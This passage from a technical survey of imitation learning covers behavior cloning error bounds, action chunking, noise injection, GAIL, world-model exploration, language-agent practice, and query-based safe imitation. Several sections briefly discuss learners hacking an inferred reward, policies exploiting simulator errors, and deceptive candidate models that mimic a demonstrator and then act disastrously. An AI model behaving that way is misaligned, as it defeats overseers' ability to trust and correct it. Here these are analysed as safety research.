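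This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that cloning fails on every stable system. It also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*. Their learner uses an approximate model of the system to penalize errors that would grow, and a low-level controller corrects for the model's inaccuracies. They point out that gusts of wind or inaccuracies in the model can carry even a perfect copy of the expert into unfamiliar situations.

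Policies that are not simple can sometimes avoid exponential error growth. Suppose x doubles at each step and the learner does not know whether it also changes sign. A policy with memory can take one action, observe what happens to x, and choose the right correction from then on. A deterministic policy without memory can also avoid this growth if its response can change abruptly as x approaches 0.

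Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for systems that are stable only with the expert in control, any method that learns from expert recordings alone has a worst-case error of order min(2^H × ε, 1). This holds even if the policy is random, abrupt or has perfect memory. At this rate, an error of one in a million reaches the maximum of 1 after 20 steps. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, about 61 for a horizon of 1,000, so tricks like the one with memory may still work in very small systems.

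### Recordings that cover more ground

In the two-system example, the learner can't learn anything about x from the recordings because the expert never lets x vary. A few trajectories with x slightly off would have shown which system it was and how the expert responds.

Simchowitz and colleagues use this to prove that once plain behavior cloning's error on the recordings is small enough, its error in operation grows only in proportion to the horizon. The proof assumes that the expert's states at each step have a smooth probability density spread widely over all directions, and that both policies are smooth. It also assumes that the system is stable with the expert in control, though the system does not have to be stable by itself.

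Skilled experts tend to produce narrow data, and collecting more of it does little to widen it. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations from a program that imitates the narrow, smooth movements of people. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on both tasks, despite the endless supply of data. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better.

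### Executing several actions without looking

In action chunking, the policy observes the situation, chooses the next ℓ actions, and executes them all before it observes again. If the system is stable by itself, a deviation shrinks while these actions run, even without the policy responding to it. A policy that reacts at every step may amplify the deviation.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking works under these conditions:

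- The real system is exponentially stable in open loop.
- The policies' actions change at a limited rate as the situation changes.
- The learned chunks are the ones that some policy would produce in an imagined system that it keeps stable. The imagined system need not resemble the real one.
- The chunks are longer than a threshold that depends on the stability constants, but only logarithmically.

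The squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most the squared error on the recordings times a constant that does not depend on the horizon. For a rough idea of the chunk length, suppose that each new observation can multiply a deviation by 10 and that the system shrinks deviations by 10% a step. A chunk of 22 steps is then enough to make the deviation smaller at the end than at the start.

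Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of Simchowitz and colleagues' hard system. All their clones had a training error of at most one in a million. The clone that chose one action at a time still drifted exponentially, and longer chunks of actions reduced the drift. On Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, success depended more on executing several actions in a row than on merely predicting them. Very long chunks did worse, since 32 actions meant about a second and a half without a new observation. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is not stable by itself.

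It is less clear whether ordinary robot tasks meet the stability condition. Zhang and colleagues argue that many do, because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to whatever position the policy commands. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this in 12 simulated manipulation tasks by disturbing one action, replaying the following actions unchanged, and tracking the deviation for 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the states. In the rest, it mostly changed too slowly to count as either. Errors typically grew fast for a few steps and then leveled off, which fits neither the steady shrinking in the theorem nor the endless growth in the lower bound. Letting the policy react at every step rarely made the errors shrink.

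Chunking may also help for reasons that have little to do with stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. An older observation comes from before much error has built up, so it looks more like the recordings. Using older observations also helps the policy copy pauses. A person who grips a drawer handle may wait a moment before pulling, and the current observation alone doesn't show how long the policy has already waited. On Tool Hang, however, single-step policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, chunked policies 75.2% and delayed policies 51.6%,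 so delay explained only part of chunking's advantage there.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, in smooth systems that are not assumed to be stable, acting in chunks of k steps reduces the worst-case growth factor from 2^H to about (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, it falls from about 10^30 to about 26 billion, which is still too large to give any assurance about a real machine.

### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

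If the system is stable only with the expert in control, chunking is unreliable and the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues propose a simple way to change them, which would work as follows in the car.

1. The expert drives half of the trips normally.
2. On the other half, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each of her steering commands before the car executes it.
3. The recording stores the command she gave, without the disturbance.
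4. The engineers train an ordinary clone on all the trips together.

The disturbances push the car off its usual path, and the recordings show how the driver brings it back. Both the noise and the clone's errors act through the steering, so the noise most often produces the deviations that the system amplifies most. The clone therefore gets the most training data on the deviations where it is most needed, and nobody has to identify them in advance.

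The theorem requires that the system be stable with the expert in control, that the system and the policies be smooth, and that the noise level σ stay below a limit set by that smoothness. The squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on the mixed recordings. With H = 300 steps, H/σ² is 1,200 at σ = 0.5 and 120,000 at σ = 0.05, so the bound is tightest when σ is as large as the limit allows.

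The undisturbed trips matter because noise can keep the expert away from the states she normally visits. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the expert moves to a target in one step and stays there. When noise is added in many dimensions, she almost always ends up some distance from the target. A clone can then match every noisy recording perfectly and still do the wrong thing at the target.

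Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, an older technique that also disturbs the expert but adjusts the noise after each round to resemble the learner's errors. The tasks were HalfCheetah and Humanoid; in Humanoid, a simulated human body has to run without falling over. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each run lasted up to 300 steps. DAgger and DART split their trajectories across five rounds of data collection and retraining, while noise injection collected the same number all at once. The researchers trained five clones for each setting and tested them on 100 runs.

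The HalfCheetah experiments tested noise levels from 0 to 1, where 1 disturbs each control signal by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With enough noise, the clones performed about as well as those trained with DAgger and DART. The training data had to contain the intended commands, because clones trained on the disturbed ones failed badly at the highest noise level. The exact share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

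On Humanoid, the noise levels were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Noise injection reliably improved the cloned policies, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to poor runs by DAgger's partly trained policies and to DART adjusting its noise too aggressively. The experiments cover only two simulated bodies, but they show that a learner can sometimes match DAgger without querying the expert.

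### Who bears the risk

Noise injection moves the burden of learning to recover from mistakes to the demonstration. With DAgger, a partly trained policy drives and the expert labels its mistakes afterwards. With noise injection, the expert drives while noise disturbs the car's controls. Her task is more natural because the car responds to what she does, and the engineers can choose how large the disturbances are and where they occur. But she is at risk if a disturbance turns out to be too large.

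This happened in the Humanoid experiment, where the expert sometimes fell during noisy demonstrations. The researchers capped the noise at the level where falls cut the recorded time to about 80% of the maximum. Falls do no damage in simulation, but a noise level chosen this way would be unacceptable for a real robot, and the smaller levels that people would accept give a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues concede that equal noise in every direction may also be unsuitable for robots doing delicate work with their hands.

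The method also needs an expert who is still available to demonstrate, because the steering must be disturbed while the expert drives. Engineers who have only old driving logs cannot use it. The stability condition assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances. This is false on a road beside a ravine, where the noise could cause an accident.

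## Practicing in the environment with neither reward nor expert

Engineers who can get nothing more from the expert may still have the car or a simulator of it. A learner that practices with either one sees how the environment responds to its own actions, whereas the exponential lower bounds are for learners that never see this. But nobody scores or corrects the practice, so the learner has to judge its runs by comparing them with the recordings of the expert.

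### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the expert's behavior scores low on some unknown cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) starts from a version that works roughly as follows.

1. The program guesses a cost for every situation and action.
2. The learner practices by reinforcement learning until it finds the policy with the lowest total cost, less a bonus for varied behavior.
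3. The program compares that policy's total cost with the expert's total cost on the recordings.
4. It changes the cost function to make the expert cheaper relative to the learner, and returns to step 2.

The bonus is the further principle that inverse reinforcement learning needs, because it favors policies that are no more predictable than the recordings require. The loop is slow because the program has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in step 2 for every guess.

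Older methods simplified the guessing by assuming the cost was a weighted sum of a few features chosen by hand, such as the car's speed and its distance from the center of the lane. A learner that matches the expert's average on every feature does as well as she does under any cost of this form. But if the true cost also depends on an unlisted feature, such as the gap to cyclists, the learner can match every listed feature and still pass cyclists dangerously close.

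### A classifier in place of the reward

Ho and Ermon worked out what policy this loop would produce if the cost could be any function at all. They proved that it would visit every situation–action pair exactly as often as the expert does. In practice, exact matching is useless, because a finite set of recordings omits many situations that the expert would sometimes enter, and the learner would have to avoid them all. Their own method, known as GAIL, uses a classifier to match the frequencies approximately:

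1. The learner acts under its current policy, and the program stores the situation–action pairs.
2. The program trains a classifier D on these pairs and the expert's. D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner.
3. The learner treats ln D(s, a) as a cost and takes one small reinforcement learning step to reduce its total.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat.

A pair scores about −0.01 if the classifier puts the probability at 99%, and −2.3 if it puts it at 10%, so the learner raises its score by moving toward pairs that look like the expert's. The total also includes the scores of everything that follows an action, whereas behavior cloning's loss treats each moment separately.

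Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained by reinforcement learning. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with every number of recordings they tried. On Humanoid, it always matched the expert, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on Reacher, an arm-control task.

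GAIL needs fewer expert recordings but a lot of practice. It took about as many trial steps as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost function. Ho and Ermon explain that GAIL explores at random to find out which actions bring its behavior closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can query the expert.

### Why practice can limit compounding errors

Swamy and colleagues describe methods like GAIL as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and a discriminator looks for a reward function under which that policy scores worse than the expert. If the largest gap the discriminator can find is ε per step, the learner's regret is at most of order Hε. Offline methods with an error of the same size on the expert's recordings can have regret of order H²ε.

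Their CLIFF environment shows why, because one wrong action there leaves the learner stuck for the rest of the run. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and a clone has a 10% chance of taking the wrong action at the start. On the recordings, the clone's error averages only 0.0001 per step, because it affects one step in 1,000. In operation, the same error loses the clone about 100 points per run on average.

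If the learner practices, one run in ten ends at the bottom of the cliff, where the expert never goes. The discriminator can count every step spent there, so the measured gap is about 0.1 per step. To reduce the gap to 0.0001, the learner must cut the chance of the wrong action to one in 10,000, which lowers its expected loss to about 0.1 points.

Practice therefore makes the measured error a better guide to the loss, but it doesn't make the wrong action easier to avoid. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

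- The learner's candidate policies include the expert's, and the discriminator's candidate rewards include the true one.
- Training comes close to solving the game.
- The learner practices in the real world or in an accurate simulator.
- The learner can see everything on which the reward depends. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes that a learner can't solve the game directly if part of the context is hidden, because it can't compute the scores.

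Solving the game can be very hard. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. With two actions and 30 steps, the tree has about a billion complete paths, and a learner that matches rewards over whole runs may have to search them all. A learner that copies the expert's choice at each recorded branch compares only 60 options. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also warns that inverse reinforcement learning may have to explore every path in the worst case.

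Recordings can make this search much easier if the learner uses them one step at a time. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* proves that in a family of such environments, the number of runs any reinforcement learner needs grows exponentially with the horizon, even though it sees the reward. With a single recording of the situations the expert passed through, the number is only proportional to the horizon, because the learner can try both actions at each branch and keep the one that leads to the next recorded situation.

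The comparison between Hε and H²ε also leaves out how much data each method needs to reach a given ε. When Foster and colleagues counted recorded trajectories instead, plain cloning could often avoid the extra factor of H. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also compares data requirements, for experts who may act partly at random. The number of recordings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies for cloning, and with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions for the paper's method, which learns a model of the environment through practice.

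If these logarithms are 20 and 5, practice reduces the number of recordings needed by about three quarters, ignoring constants. But the learner also needs enough trial runs to find out how the environment works. If the reward is as hard to describe as the policy, practice doesn't reduce the number of recordings needed.

### An assumption that an expert can remove

*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* also shows that a learner without queries may lack records of the expert's actions. Its method, FAIL, uses recordings that contain only the situations the expert encountered, and learns a separate policy for each step. To learn the policy for step h, the learner runs the policies it already has and then tries random actions. It uses the results to find a policy that leads to situations at step h+1 that a set of discriminators can't easily distinguish from the expert's.

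The learner is then in slightly different situations from the expert's, and the discriminators may have missed a difference that matters later. If they check only speed, they won't notice that the car is in the wrong lane, although the lane determines where it goes at the next junction. FAIL therefore needs each set of discriminators to be rich enough to detect any difference that the next set would detect after one more step by the expert. The shortfall is called the inherent Bellman error, b, and the regret bound is

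H²b + H²ε.

More data reduces ε but not b. The total cost in this setting is at most 1, so with 100 steps a shortfall of 0.0001 makes the bound vacuous. Unlimited discriminators would have no shortfall, but they could tell apart any two finite batches of data, even two from the same policy. The shortfall also disappears in special cases, such as environments that change smoothly in a known way.

Having an expert take over for single steps removes the shortfall in general. The program compares the result of each takeover with the learner's own next step. Both start from the same place, so earlier differences don't distort the comparison. The bound becomes Hε, which is 0.01 for 100 steps and ε = 0.0001.

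*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) found a related benefit of asking the expert for actions. With these queries, a learner only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect after each action if the expert acts from then on. This can be much simpler than the expert's policy, which may include arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Being able to represent only the reward is not always enough, even with queries. In the experiments, their method's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

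### Exploring where recovery is possible

To reduce trial runs in the real environment, many methods fit a world model, or learned simulator, to the data and let the policy practice mostly inside it. The policy may then exploit the model's errors, choosing actions that look good only because the model predicts their results wrongly. An earlier method, CMIL, discourages this by penalizing actions whose predicted results differ across ten versions of the model.

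Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, point out a drawback of this caution. The cautious policy also collects the real data, so the model doesn't improve in the situations that the policy avoids. A delay or a push may later force the policy into one of them. Their method, RECON, keeps the cautious main policy and adds a second policy, the explorer, to collect data:

1. Inside the world model, the explorer imagines a short run.
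2. From the end of that run, the program lets the main policy act for five imagined steps.
3. A classifier scores how closely the last three of these steps resemble the expert's behavior, compared with the main policy's usual score. The best result becomes a recoverability score between 0 and 1.
4. The program multiplies the explorer's reward for model disagreement by this score.

This directs the explorer to situations that the model predicts poorly but from which the main policy can probably return. Unlike the recoverability constant μ, the score concerns recovery without the expert's help. In a real run of 500 steps, the explorer controls 15 windows of 10 steps each and the main policy controls the other 350. Only the main policy remains after training.

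Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL on eight simulated tasks, with three training runs for each. RECON raised the success rate from 41% to 100% in PointMaze and from 30% to 70% in a task where a robot arm closes a faucet. When the researchers delayed the faucet policies' actions by one or two steps, CMIL succeeded 5% of the time and RECON 85%. RECON did slightly worse than CMIL at pressing a handle (70% against 75%), and both methods nearly always failed at hammering. Three training runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences.

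An explorer that looked for model disagreement but did not use the recoverability score did worse later in training, most clearly in PointMaze and a walking task. This suggests that choosing which unfamiliar situations to visit helps.

### Language agents that try the alternatives

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models that use websites and software tools. These environments often provide no reliable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was correct.

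The agent goes back to each situation in the expert's recordings, tries several actions of its own, and stores what happens next. In a flight-booking task, it might enter an invalid date and see an error message. These results become training data in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the model learns to predict the result of each action before ordinary cloning begins. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, writes out why the expert's action was better, and trains on that explanation together with the expert's action.

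They tested both methods on eight benchmarks with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both beat plain cloning in every combination. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores in percent were:

| Benchmark | Cloning | Implicit world modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments in text) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
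| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by searching) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (web navigation) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On WebShop, practice with an eighth of the recordings beat cloning on the full set. Seeing the results of the actions seems to matter, because when the model wrote explanations without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell to 25.0%, well below plain cloning.

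Self-reflection treats the expert's action as the better one even when an alternative would also have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found it worked best with only two to four alternatives per situation, partly for this reason. Each trial also goes only one step away from a recorded situation, so the agent gets little practice at recovering from a long series of mistakes.

### The risks of unsupervised practice

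An agent that clicks the wrong button in a copy of a shop's website does no harm, but on the live site it might place an order. The methods in this section learn partly by making such mistakes, with no expert to intervene. Algorithms based on their theory can even favor risky practice. In each round, the algorithm of Li and colleagues takes all the models of the environment that fit its data reasonably well, picks the most favorable one, and runs the policy that would do best in it. This is an efficient way to learn, but on a real road the agent would try risky actions because they might turn out well.

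The substitute reward doesn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. In GAIL, the best possible classifier sets D to the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's. In a situation that the expert never enters, D is 1 and the penalty, ln D, is 0, its highest possible value. A car stopped harmlessly on the verge therefore gets the same penalty at that moment as a car in a head-on collision. The collision is penalized more only if it keeps the learner away from the expert's situations for longer. Some other methods infer explicit safety constraints from demonstrations.

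RECON's preference for recoverable situations addresses part of this problem but doesn't guarantee safety. The recoverability score covers only five steps ahead and comes from the same world model whose weak spots the explorer is looking for. The reported results also measure the finished main policy, not what happened while the explorer was in control.

A learner can also exploit an inferred reward. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that the usual practice of training the reward and the policy together is unstable and often leads to reward hacking, because the reward never learns the value of regions that the policy fails to explore. They propose learning the reward from expert data alone, so that people can inspect and correct it before any agent uses it.

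This position paper does not include a performance comparison. There is some evidence against keeping a reward fixed during training. Swamy and colleagues compared their own method, which keeps updating its discriminator, with SQIL, which keeps its reward fixed. SQIL's performance collapsed on their simulated control tasks, while their method's did not. They attribute the difference to the updates, which account for changes in the learner's behavior. Malomgré and Simoens would instead have people and automated testers repeatedly search the reward for flaws and patch them, which could work only for the flaws they find.

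Practicing in a simulator avoids real crashes, but the policy may then rely on the simulator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's real score and its score in a learned model. For example, when each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and counts 1% less than the previous step's, total scores lie between −100 and 100. If the model's predicted probabilities for the next situation are off by an average of 1%, the bound allows the two scores to differ by up to 198, almost the whole range.

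This is a worst case, and the average covers the situations that the policy reaches in reality. Engineers can't measure that average from the expert's recordings alone. To check the simulator in those situations, they eventually have to run the policy on the real machine.

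## Bounds on rare harmful events when the imitator can ask for help

Most of the guarantees so far assume a fresh start after each trip. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator acts in a single run that never ends, and its environment may change over time and respond to its actions in any way. The imitator gets no reward and starts with no recordings. At any step it can hand the decision to the demonstrator, and it learns only from the decisions she makes.

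The engineers must supply a list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's policy. The list can be infinite (for example, every program that runs within a certain time limit), and the candidates may act partly at random. Each candidate gets a starting weight, and the weights sum to 1.

### How the imitator chooses

1. Whenever the demonstrator picks an action, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
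2. The program ranks the candidates by weight and makes a shortlist. A candidate gets onto it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With α = 0.01, the shortlist has at most 100 candidates.
3. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate on the shortlist gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The leftover, θ, is the probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

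Suppose that the car reaches a railway crossing with the warning lights flashing, and that there are only two candidates, with equal weights.

| | Stop | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Candidate B | 40% | 60% |
| Lowest | 40% | 0.1% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 40.1%, so the imitator queries the driver 59.9% of the time. If A describes her correctly, the total chance of crossing is 0.1% + 59.9% × 0.1%, or about 0.16%, which is 1.6 times her own rate. The total is higher because the crossings the imitator makes without querying her already match her rate, and her answers add a few more.

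Each time she answers "stop", A's weight grows about 2.5 times relative to B's. After six such answers, which take about ten visits, B's weight is below 1% and B drops off the shortlist. From then on the imitator copies A exactly and no longer asks at crossings.

A wrong candidate can only lower the probability that the imitator acts unaided. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is on the shortlist, the imitator never takes an action unaided more often than she would. This matters most when a candidate predicts her perfectly for years and then predicts something disastrous at a critical moment, which is the case Cohen (2021) had in mind in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The protection covers only pure imitation, because reinforcement learning can raise the probabilities again even when it is kept close to such an imitator.

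### The theorems

Let w be the starting weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Both the query bound and the rare-event bound depend on

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Under Theorem 1, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole run is at most s. If θ stayed above 10%, every step would add at least 0.001 and the sum would grow without limit, so the imitator must query less and less often. It may never stop completely, though. If θ = 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum of the cubes is finite but the expected number of queries keeps growing. The exponent is three because the proof first bounds the squared disagreement on decisions the demonstrator makes, and the imitator sees such a decision only with probability θ, which gives the extra factor of θ.

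A small w raises the limit because many wrong candidates may start with more weight than the true one. The limit also rises when α is small, because the shortlist is then longer and produces more disagreement.

Theorem 2 still gives a reason to choose a small α, because it guarantees that the true policy stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This holds because the reciprocal of the true policy's current weight never rises on average. For example, if w = 0.1, the reciprocal starts at 10. If α = 0.01, the true policy can drop off the shortlist only if the reciprocal exceeds 100, and the chance that it ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten.

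At the railway crossing, w is 0.5, so the chance of losing the true policy is at most 2%, and the actual chance is about 0.2%. If A is right but the driver happens to cross on one of her first two answers, A drops off the shortlist. With only B left, the imitator never asks at a crossing again and drives through the flashing lights 60% of the time.

Theorem 5 concerns rare events. Choose any event in the first t steps, and let P be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that the event happens with the imitator, while the true policy stays on the shortlist, is at most

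t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³, where x = t²s/(27P).

As P shrinks, x grows and the bound falls, but only about as fast as the cube of a logarithm. A higher t or s weakens the bound.

In the proof, each step multiplies the probability of any particular history by at most 1 + θ. The product of these factors would be small if θ were always small, but Theorem 1 limits θ only on average. The event may occur in exactly those unusual runs where the imitator asks for help far more than normal. The rarer the event, the more unusual those runs can be, which is why the bound is so weak.

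The theorem also requires the environment to respond the same way no matter who chose the action. It would not apply if other drivers recognized the car as self-driving and cut in front of it more often.

### The travel agency test

The simulated travel agent has three clients. At each step, one client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/16. The agent answers four yes-or-no questions about the restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

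Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^-14 and ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 steps each. No client quit, and the imitator made about 487 queries per run, with a spread of about 53. That is about 4% of the requests, since no client asks for anything on most steps. At step 1,000 of one run, the highest-ranked candidate gave one combination of answers a probability of 22%, but another candidate on the shortlist gave it 11%, so the imitator used the lower figure.

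If all candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50 here, so the imitator asked for help far less often than Theorem 1 allows. The conditions were favorable, however, because the true policy was on the list and the recommendations didn't affect what the clients asked for next. The experiment also didn't compare the imitator with an ordinary clone, and 20 runs without a loss are compatible with up to a 14% chance of losing a client in any one run.

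### How rare an event has to be

Take two actions, α = 0.01, w = 0.1 and a single step. Then s = 2 × 252 × 10^6 = 504 million. Solving the rare-event bound for the point where it equals 1 gives

P = e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)) = e^(−796) ≈ 2 × 10^-346.

The theorem therefore gives no useful bound on an event unless P, the demonstrator's probability of causing it, is lower than the probability of a fair coin landing heads 1,148 times in a row. For a bound of one in a million, P must be about 10^-34,568. Over 1,000 steps, P must be under about 10^-34,561 even for a bound below 1.

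There is also a 10% chance that the true policy drops off the shortlist, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires α = 10^-7, and the event's probability under the demonstrator must then be below about 10^-34,600,000 for a single step.

An inequality within the proof gives a much tighter bound for short runs. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the event's probability, so t steps can multiply it by at most 2^t. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator, its chance under the imitator is at most two in a billion after one step and about one in a thousand after 20. With these parameters, Theorem 5 becomes useful at a higher P than the doubling argument only after about 1.5 billion steps, when both require extremely small probabilities.

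Theorem 5 still shows that safe imitation is possible in principle. Over any fixed number of steps, provided that the true policy stays on the shortlist, an event's probability with the imitator goes to zero as its probability with the demonstrator does. An event that the demonstrator never causes doesn't happen with the imitator either. The engineers don't have to say in advance which events are harmful, and the environment doesn't have to restart. The theorem doesn't certify that a real system is safe. It also doesn't limit expected harm if the damage from an event can grow in proportion to its rarity, because the bound falls much more slowly than P does.

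Cohen thought a bound directly proportional to the demonstrator's probability was probably achievable. In the discussion under his post, he gave a 75% chance that the weakness was in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

### How many wrong candidates there are

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described a case where any such learner must ask for help very often. There are N equally weighted candidates, and at each decision a different one disagrees with the rest. That candidate might be the true policy, so the learner has to ask, and each answer eliminates only one wrong candidate. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. The commenter estimated that a realistic model of a person could have a starting weight below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of queries hopelessly large.

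Cohen agreed about the worst case and said his proven bound was even worse. He expected real evidence to be far more informative, because almost any observation would contradict at least half of the wrong candidates. The number of queries would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, at least at first. Eventually, the remaining wrong candidates might be ones that predict the demonstrator perfectly except at one chosen moment.

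Another commenter sketched a method for a deterministic demonstrator with two actions. Suppose the dangerous candidates have total weight at most ε and the true policy has weight at least δ. The learner acts if the candidates that favor one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it asks for help. At first, each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once about ε/δ candidates are left, each answer eliminates at least one. The learner makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries in total, or about 1,010 for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001.

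The main uncertainty is therefore the ratio of dangerous weight to true weight. One participant thought it might be 2^100 or more. Cohen's best guess was that the true policy is simpler than a deceptive one, because a deceptive candidate must predict the demonstrator correctly and also determine when to stop.

### Taking the query away

Now suppose the imitator has a fixed set of recordings and can never ask for help. Cohen and colleagues do not treat this case, so most of what follows is an analysis of their proof rather than a published theorem.

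Theorem 2 still holds without queries, because it concerns only how the demonstrator's recorded actions change the weights. Theorem 1 fails, because disagreement shrinks in the original algorithm when the imitator asks the demonstrator for help in the situations that cause it. If no recording shows a crossing with flashing lights, the leftover there stays at 59.9% forever. Theorem 5 needs both Theorem 1 and the limit of 1 + θ per step, and whether that limit holds depends on what replaces the query.

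| Use of the leftover | Most that one step can multiply an action's probability | Chance of crossing if A is right |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 + θ | 0.16% |
| Rescale the other probabilities | 1/(1 − θ) | 0.25% |
| Always stop | No limit for stopping, 1 for crossing | 0.10% |
| Always cross | No limit for crossing, 1 for stopping | 60% |
| End the run | 1 | 0.10% |

Rescaling divides the lowest probabilities by their sum. When θ is small, the resulting factor is close to the one with querying, but at θ = 99% it is 100 instead of 1.99. If the candidates have no action in common, the sum is zero and the rescaled probabilities are undefined. The factors multiply over time, so if θ stayed at 59.9%, 20 steps could make a particular history more than 80 million times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator.

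No rule that always chooses an action can improve on this guarantee. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) study how to combine several generative models when some may be unsafe. The strictest version of their method also uses the lowest probability that any model assigns. They prove that rescaling has the best worst-case factor among rules that never abstain. This is because the probabilities of such a rule add up to 1, while the lowest probabilities add up to only 1 − θ, so the rule must give at least one action at least 1/(1 − θ) times its lowest probability. A query avoids this limit because the demonstrator knows her own policy.

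With a default action, the guarantee still holds for every other action at that step, but not for the default itself, which the imitator may take constantly even if the demonstrator never would. Stopping is a sensible default in front of a railway crossing but a terrible one on the tracks. The engineers therefore need to know an action that is safe wherever the candidates might disagree, and the original theorem assumes no such knowledge. The default can also take the car into situations the demonstrator would never reach, so comparing the imitator's whole run with hers no longer works.

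Ending the run preserves the most safety. If the true policy is on the shortlist, every history up to that point is at most as likely as with the demonstrator, and so is any harmful event before the end. This bound does not depend on s or t. It is a stronger safety result than Theorem 5, but it assumes that ending the run is harmless, and the imitator may achieve very little. For example, its chance of getting past ten flashing crossings without ending the run is about one in 9,300. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about the strictest version of their method, in which a single adversarial model can force the system to abstain.

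### Learners that ask too rarely

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of weighted candidates with a notion of similarity between situations. At every step, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm). The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes over T steps. The learner never observes the probabilities. It can only ask a mentor, who follows a fixed policy, what to do in the current situation.

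Local generalization is the assumption that a mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If the learner in situation x uses the advice for situation x′ instead of the advice for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Being able to ask for help isn't enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe. "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" first considers any learner that queries its mentor on a share of steps that goes to zero as the total number of steps, T, grows. It proves that in the worst case, such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

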